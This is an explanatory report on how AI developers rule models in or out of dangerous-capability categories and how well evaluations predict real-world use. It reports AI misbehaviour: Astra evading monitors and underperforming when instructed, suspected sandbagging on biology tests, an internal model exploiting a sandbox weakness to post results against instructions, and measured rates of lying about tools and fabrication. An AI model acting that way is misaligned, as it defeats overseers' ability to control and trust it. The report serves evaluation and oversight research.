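The amount of evidence a panel needs depends on what its mistakes would cost. Let C be the cost of applying safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, including lost sales and blocked research. Let L be the cost of omitting safeguards that turn out to be necessary. If p is the probability that the system is above the threshold, applying the safeguards has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and omitting them has an expected loss of pL. Applying them is better when

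p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 99, the panel should treat the system as above the threshold whenever the probability that it is above exceeds 1%. A panel that was 98% sure Heron was harmless would still apply the safeguards. The formula is an illustration, not any developer's stated rule, but it shows how a developer can reasonably restrict a model that it thinks is probably below the threshold.

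The formula assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevented only half, L would be 49.5 and the cut-off would rise to about 2%. L also falls if attackers can already get an equally capable system elsewhere, which is why several frameworks have clauses about competitors' models.

A failed test must be very reliable evidence to bring the probability that a system is above the threshold below 1%. Suppose the panel initially gives Heron a 10% chance of being above the threshold, and Heron then fails the mapping task, which systems below the threshold fail 90% of the time. If a system above the threshold would fail only 5% of the time, through poor elicitation or bad luck, Heron's probability falls to about 0.6%, and the panel can rule it out. If a system above the threshold would fail 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 2.4%, and the panel should apply the safeguards.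 The same result can therefore lead to either category, depending on how much effort the evaluators put into helping Heron succeed.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could give this help, but it had clearly ruled it out for every earlier model.

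Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about 63%, and those with only the internet scored about 25%. The model clearly improved the plans. The trial couldn't show whether it would also help someone make a weapon, because a written exercise can't measure how often a better plan leads to success. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without settling that question, but ruled out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4.

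The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, lists the biology tests Anthropic used for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the tests for the lower threshold, the model worked through long virology tasks, answered questions about laboratory images, and tried to design DNA sequences that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. The tests for the higher threshold covered creative biology and short computational projects. Anthropic published scores that would count towards ruling a model in or out. If a test has separate scores for the two purposes, a result between them doesn't support either conclusion, and the panel needs other evidence.

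In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same the next month for GPT-5's reasoning model. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI admits that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

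OpenAI tested the two systems in similar ways. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute lists long questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, and several tests of whether the model could work out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Outside evaluators from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran further tests. All these tests compare a model's written answers with what experts know. The High threshold concerns a novice, who also has to carry out the procedure by hand and notice when it goes wrong. OpenAI had to judge whether good answers might be enough for a novice to succeed, and decided that it couldn't safely assume they weren't.

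A precautionary decision can become permanent without anyone finding out whether it was necessary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a year after ChatGPT agent, still describes the company as "treating" its models as High in biology and chemistry. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has little commercial reason to pay for a long trial with novices, because a result above the threshold would change nothing and a result below it would apply only to a model the company was about to replace.

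### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first classified Astra as having Critical cyber capabilities as a precaution, then confirmed the classification 25 days later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out these capabilities, based on a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments. Critical safeguards apply during development, so OpenAI acted before it had a final answer. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions, including training and testing.

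OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes the evidence for the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included these vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra gained control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. It also found and used two *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

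Experts then tested Astra on real, well-protected software. It built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, escaping the *sandbox*, the barrier between the browser and the rest of the machine. On an operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. The training data can't contain a known solution to a zero-day, and an attack that takes over a real browser plainly works. But finding and exploiting zero-days counts as Critical only if a model can do it in "many" well-protected systems, and the announcement describes attacks on browser software and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge that a model that succeeded on some of the most heavily defended software would also succeed on other targets. This is reasonable, because makers of industrial and hospital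 software rarely spend as much on security as browser makers.

OpenAI also paraphrased its threshold loosely. *Path to Astra* describes a model that can work across many systems "without a person guiding each step", whereas the threshold excludes all human intervention. A model that needed an occasional hint would fit the paraphrase but not meet the threshold. The announcement doesn't specify how much the experts directed Astra during their assessments, so an outsider can't tell how closely Astra met the threshold.

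Later results suggest the classification was right. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used a specialised successor to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This was a different model and people helped with the work, but these results would be very surprising if Astra's successes had been flukes.

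OpenAI then had to judge separately whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of prompts designed to get around Astra's training, the model refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers, account checks and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve such requests that Astra did not refuse. *Path to Astra* both placed the model in OpenAI's highest category and declared it safe enough to release, and OpenAI released it two days later.

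### Mythos 5 and the threshold for new weapons

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reported that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" working on chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for new weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the release on 9 June, with Mythos 5 at first available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

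The two conclusions are compatible, because CB-2 as Anthropic now words it concerns replacing rare experts rather than helping them. Suppose a team with one of the world's few specialists needs two years to develop a new pathogen, and Mythos 5 cuts this to one, while a team without a specialist fails even with the model. Mythos 5 then helps the first team enormously but doesn't replace the specialist.

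A critic could object that making experts faster also makes their expertise less scarce. If a few hundred people can do the work and a model doubles each person's output, the total increases as much as it would from training a few hundred more. Anthropic could answer that scarcity protects the public mainly because most specialists would refuse to help build a weapon, and a model that assists only specialists doesn't make any of them willing.

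This answer is convincing for a terrorist group that can't recruit a specialist, but not for a government weapons programme that already employs several. The Frontier Model Forum finds a similar gap in cyber thresholds. These thresholds mostly cover help for people with little skill and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so the company's decisions about successive models aren't all based on the same wording.

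Anthropic judged in September, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 2% or a 30% chance that the judgement is wrong, and under the illustrative numbers above, either would be high enough to require the stricter category. Anthropic might reply that its existing safeguards prevent most of the harm, which would raise the cut-off. Readers can't evaluate this reply without at least a rough probability and an estimate of what the additional safeguards would achieve.

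Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results of a trial in which teams used the model on two demanding scientific tasks, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, with a limit of 16 hours. On the bacteriophage task, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 on the rare earths task. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 7.5 times the limit.

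Other results favoured a rule-out. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team that already had expertise in bacteriophages. The model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. These weaknesses are compatible with the achievements described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which include solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, because a physicist can check a calculation on paper. A biologist often has to choose which idea is worth months of laboratory work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and CB-2 concerns experts who are valuable partly because they make such choices well.

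thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what result would have placed it above. This is the most serious weakness in Anthropic's argument. If a feasibility score of 3 means the model is below the threshold, a reader needs to know whether 5 would as well. Without a figure set in advance, each new model can score slightly higher than the last and still seem to belong in the same category.

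### Why rule-outs weaken as models improve

A rule-out needs a task that the system fails, and as systems improve, evaluators run out of easy tasks that the systems still fail. Suppose the developer later gives Heron's successor the same mapping task, again starting with a 10% chance that the system is above the threshold. When Heron took the task, only 10% of systems below the threshold could pass it, so a pass would have raised the probability to about 51%. Now 80% of them can, so when the successor passes, the probability rises only to about 12%. The result barely helps the panel tell dangerous systems from harmless ones.

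The developer then needs a harder task, closer to the harm. The Future of Life Institute describes an early case from 2025, when Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with cyber attacks. The test used eight challenges covering four skills, such as finding targets and building tools. The model passed the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind judged that it hadn't reached the Critical level. Ruling out that level then depended on fewer, harder tasks and on how the company interpreted them.

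By November 2026 OpenAI was trying to measure biological abilities well beyond the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High biological capability from the tests for Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new tests. Bio-Probe tests whether the model can predict if experiments will support particular hypotheses. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which the model can't have memorised. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent methods for making predictions in biology, and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In the third test, the outside evaluator Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and run a simulated laboratory project that involved modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms.

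OpenAI and Sequitur call these tests exploratory. They measure skills that a weapons specialist would probably need, but nobody has shown that a system that fails them couldn't replace one. A model that predicts experimental results poorly could still be dangerous if it could run enough experiments. To rule out that danger with these tests, OpenAI would have to show that the skills are necessary as well as useful.

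The results for GPT-6.2 Astra also conflicted. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical. Sequitur found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was generally weak at devising threats. OpenAI kept the model at High, but also began preparing for one that crosses the Critical threshold in biology by developing four detailed scenarios to guide its safeguards.

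thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. The evaluators may also simply have measured different skills, and small samples could account for some of the disagreement. But the suspicion is no longer far-fetched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform and evade monitoring, it could do so without the monitors noticing. They found this by giving explicit instructions, so it doesn't establish that Astra underperforms unprompted. It does mean that OpenAI can't treat a failure as proof of inability merely because the model's written reasoning looks innocent. Rule-ins don't have this problem, since a system can't pretend to have broken into a browser.

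Critical is OpenAI's highest cybersecurity category, so a model that reaches it may keep improving without changing category. Any stronger safeguards are then at OpenAI's discretion. Outside results on GPT-6.2 Astra's progress in cybersecurity were mixed. AISI placed it among the strongest models for cyber attacks, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

### AI research, from test scores to measured acceleration

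Developers once assessed AI research ability almost entirely by giving models tasks. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, and on two collections of its own research problems. But Anthropic also surveyed employees who were using the model. Google DeepMind used five tasks from RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on small research projects.

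A year later Anthropic relied much more on the pace of its own work. In September 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and that the resulting acceleration of its research was in line with current trends. METR tested the model, and its findings were consistent with this assessment. Comparing a model with a whole research staff requires judgement from people who work with both, because no test covers everything a research staff does.

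Measuring acceleration avoids having to guess how a score on small projects translates into faster research, but nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without the model. Employees can estimate how much time the model saves them, but people often misjudge this, and a researcher who codes twice as fast may spend the saved time waiting for experiments to finish.

The disagreement about Mythos 5.2 shows how much a classification can depend on such estimates. According to thezvi's commentary, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. thezvi argues that nobody who had read METR's report could be confident in that judgement.

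Suppose the most likely factor is 1.9 and there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 3. If the uncertainty is lognormal, a common assumption for multipliers, the chance that the factor exceeds 2 is about 43%. METR didn't present its range this way, but any similar reading puts that chance far above 1%.

Anthropic has a partial defence. The estimate concerned a later internal model, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of an earlier one, so the factor for Mythos 5.2 is probably somewhat lower. The threshold is also based on overall progress rather than researchers' productivity, which makes it harder to cross. These points could support a best guess that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but not a confident conclusion that it is. Anthropic could have either treated the model as above the threshold or explained why the burdens of precaution outweighed its benefits.

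OpenAI still relies mainly on tests to assess AI self-improvement. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The system card, as thezvi quotes it, lists five tests in two stages. In the first, a model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed and write small programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip than existing ones. In the second, it has to train a small language model in less time, improve a trained model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems.

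These tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job, and OpenAI can repeat them for every model, but they don't measure how much a model speeds up the company's research. thezvi considers them not enough on their own but adequate when combined with the company's experience using the model. He also notes that Sol and Astra score very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a general index would have given little reason to put them in different categories.

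### Developers as their own judges

In every case above, the developer wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests and decided what the results meant. A strict classification also burdens the developer, while most of the harm from a lenient one would fall on other people. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would count it as 9.9 instead of 99. Its cut-off would rise from 1% to about 9%, even if it assessed the probability honestly.

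Some developers hadn't classified their models. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, xAI reported biology and cyber tests but assigned no category under a safety framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud reported no tests of dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity or AI research.

OpenAI's decision about Astra is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism, since the company delayed parts of its own model's development and release. But a Critical rating can also be good publicity for a product sold to security professionals. Accepting a strict category that brings no commercial benefit would be better evidence of a developer's impartiality, though outsiders have few such cases to examine.

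Developers mostly answer the criticism by bringing in outside evaluators. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before its release. Outside evaluators can catch mistakes in a developer's tests, and they don't profit from the model's sales. They also make it harder for a company to ignore an inconvenient result, as METR's estimate of research acceleration did for Anthropic.

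Outside evaluators can examine only what the developer lets them examine. Rediff describes a dispute about Astra's design, which reportedly moves some of the model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal calculations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, asked OpenAI to publish details and seek an independent assessment of how the design affects monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused and the change was more limited than some reports implied. Outsiders couldn't check which description was accurate without access to the design. The extent of the change affects Astra's safeguards directly, because OpenAI's monitors read the model's reasoning.

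Outside evaluators also cannot assign the category. When Sequitur, SecureBio and the two experts reached different conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, OpenAI decided how much weight to give each. A developer could limit this discretion by publishing, before testing starts, which results would move a model into a higher category and how it will resolve disagreements among evaluators. It could still override the outcome, but it would have to do so openly.

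## Whether test results carry over to real use

*Predictive validity* is how well a test result forecasts performance or behaviour outside the test. A test can rank AI systems correctly while misstating how often each will succeed or misbehave in use, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too high still ranks people correctly by weight. Capability thresholds describe absolute levels, such as giving a novice meaningful help, so a panel that assigns categories needs to know how capable each system is as well as how the systems rank.

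The ADeLe ratings predict results on one benchmark from results on others, but a panel needs to predict what happens outside benchmarks. It may want to know whether people achieve more with a system's help, whether anyone would accept the work the system does alone, or how the system will behave after release. A test that predicts one of these well can predict another poorly.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

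When OpenAI and Anthropic classified models as a precaution in 2025, they didn't know whether good written answers would help a novice do practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this question up to that time. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked on five laboratory tasks without guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

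The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine completions are too few to establish the size of any effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But the participants with AI also tended to get further. The team tracked 22 stages of the work, and the AI group had a higher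 completion rate on 21 of them.

The same models' written results had suggested a bigger effect. The team chose the models for their scores on written biology tests, and notes that leading models outperform experts on such tests. In Anthropic's own trial, Claude Opus 4, which these participants could also use, had raised people's scores on written plans by a factor of about 2.5. Plan scores and practical success rates measure different things, so the factors aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who used 2.5 to forecast practical help would have chosen a figure near the top of the range consistent with the laboratory results.

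One likely reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then notice when the answer is wrong. On one task, the models often gave incorrect answers. Participants who used them asked for materials sooner than the others but chose correctly no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

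The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had only four hours of training with them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Better training might have produced a larger benefit. However, heavier users did no better than lighter ones on the one task where the team could compare them.

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the actual success rate was much lower. At that rate, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean an increase from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detection would require about 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

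These results are mildly reassuring about Opus 4, but they don't show that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary. They make it unlikely that the models multiplied success on a typical task by more than 2.6. Whether a 1.4-fold improvement counts as "significant" help depends on what Anthropic means by that word. The trial is weaker evidence about GPT-5, which participants could use only in the last two weeks.

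The limit of 2.6 also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. A year later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups, who would know better than novices what to ask.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Software tests also gave an optimistic picture of early-2025 models. The best could resolve about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, and METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models made skilled developers faster.

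Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a random draw decided whether they could use AI for that task. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase by writing wordier code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Defining the tasks before the draw prevented this.

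The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On average, specialists in economics forecast a 39% reduction, and specialists in machine learning forecast 38%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI could add little. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might save a lot of time on a small new project or on unfamiliar code, so the trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general.

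METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who had taken part before took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence and probably too low, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. If a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time she needs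 for a third of them but makes no difference to the rest, it saves her 17% of her time overall. If she withholds the tasks on which AI helps, the trial measures no saving.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's estimates of their own speed. METR (2026) reported in May that survey respondents estimated that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast and increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. The developers in that trial were wrong even about whether AI saved them time, so self-reports are poor evidence of how much time it saves.

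METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which everyone uses AI on the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model further, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because nobody has to give up AI in this design, AI enthusiasts have less reason to decline to take part. But the pilot covers only one task and can't show how much either model adds to what people can do without AI.

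### Passing automatic tests and getting code accepted

A model can also write code without a developer's help. Its usefulness then depends on whether the project's maintainers will merge the code, or accept it into the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison using 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first developer trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge.

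Even the submissions that passed usually lacked documentation or adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the 1.3 hours that human maintainers had taken on average to do the tasks from scratch. These figures are rough because only four of the reviewed submissions had passed.

METR (2026) later ran a larger comparison. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five models and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

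On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the score on the automatic tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

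The true gap may be somewhat smaller. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. When it checked this on a sample covering 27 issues, it found that the tests had wrongly failed a good patch on only one. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests far more often, but it covered only the issues that models fail most. If faulty tests are more common than METR's sample suggests, maintainers would accept some of the patches that METR counted as failures.

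Acceptance isn't a perfect measure of good work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reviews earlier research on what gets merged. In one study of 659,501 proposed changes, a contributor's previous dealings with a project affected acceptance more than the inclusion of tests did. A second study found no visible reason for a third of the rejections of AI agents' work, and another found that a merge is a poor guide to the code's later quality. METR's maintainers couldn't favour contributors they knew, because METR hid who had written each patch.

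Human review also limits how much firms gain from faster coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly describes developers using AI to write much more code without a matching increase in software releases. An AI company that used the amount of code its models write to measure how much they speed up its research could therefore wrongly conclude that it had crossed a threshold.

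### Replaying conversations to forecast misbehaviour

How a model behaves after release depends on what people ask it, and evaluators who write their own prompts have to guess this. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers proposed using real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
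2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another model apply them to count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

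The team forecast how often GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations. The table gives eight of the results as rates per 100,000 replies. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate | Forecast error |
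|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Almost none |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | High by a factor of 1.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | High by a factor of 1.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Low by a factor of 1.7 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Low by a factor of 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Low by a factor of 3.0 |
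| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Low by a factor of 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Low by a factor of 21 |

The forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories, too high in seven, and equal to the actual rate, after rounding, in one. Five forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind, because a developer who relied on them would have expected the model to behave better than it did after release.

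Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods, one of which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation beat this no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across the categories was no better. The average depends heavily on lying about tools, where the simulation did much better, and fabricating facts, where it did worse by a slightly larger margin. The simulation did better where behaviour changed most, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The no-change forecast is hard to beat when rates are stable, but it can't predict a new problem.

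The other baseline uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The team fitted the relationship between earlier models' results on these prompts and their actual rates, and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rates. The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories the prompts cover. It also predicted more often whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases across three releases where a rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. With smaller changes included, the counts were 20 and 16 out of 27.

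The team registered its forecasts before release, which gives them more weight than a comparison made afterwards. But it then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. The team therefore doesn't treat the advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed.

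Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. This correlation makes the method look more accurate than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. Even forecasts that were wrong by a factor of three would usually rank them in roughly the right order.

To find out where the errors came from, the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. The conversations and the model were the same as in actual use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulator. The simulator accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Replaying a conversation is especially difficult when the model uses tools, because a web page or file may have changed since the original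 conversation.

For coding work, the team had a second model simulate the tools. When this model had only basic information, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the team also gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the sessions apart. Realistic sessions should give better forecasts, but the judge's failure doesn't prove that a more capable model would also miss the differences.

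Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts, the team could correctly pick the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An outsider could use such forecasts to question a developer's claims, but not to verify a particular rate.

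### Failures that old conversations don't contain

Replaying past conversations can reveal only the failures that those conversations provoke. If a model causes a catastrophe once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

New abilities create a further gap, because people give a more capable model work they wouldn't have given its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. It misbehaved during limited use inside the company, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught. On one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then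 posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

The simulation for ChatGPT generates only one reply per conversation, so it couldn't have shown an hour of repeated attempts. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they studied ordinary chat. OpenAI paused access to the long-running model and built new tests from the incidents. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, though it gives no figures. Tests built from real failures may therefore predict similar failures well, but they can only be built after the first failures have happened.

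### Why rankings survive better than rates

Written biology tests and automatic code checks overestimated how useful models would be to people, while the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts were underestimates of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. Overestimating usefulness may lead a developer to impose unnecessary safeguards, whereas underestimating misbehaviour leaves users exposed to it. Capability tests can also underestimate what a model can do, as AISI found when larger token budgets revealed attacks that its usual limits had hidden.

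Of the classifications examined so far, the Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra required the least extrapolation, because OpenAI based it partly on attacks against real software. The High ratings in biology still depend on the unproven assumption that performance on written answers carries over to practical work.

Models' rankings on tests have carried over to real use better than their exact rates have. OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in actual use. Models that reason a lot about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in use than in comparable tests, so the tests understated their actual rates. But models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in use.

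A ranking based on test scores still holds in real use if the differences between the test and real use affect every system about equally. Suppose two models pass the automatic tests on 70% and 50% of coding tasks, and maintainers reject half of each model's passing patches. The acceptance rates are then 35% and 25%, much lower than the test scores but in the same order. If maintainers instead reject 60% of the first model's passing patches and 40% of the second's, the acceptance rates are 28% and 30%, and the order is reversed.

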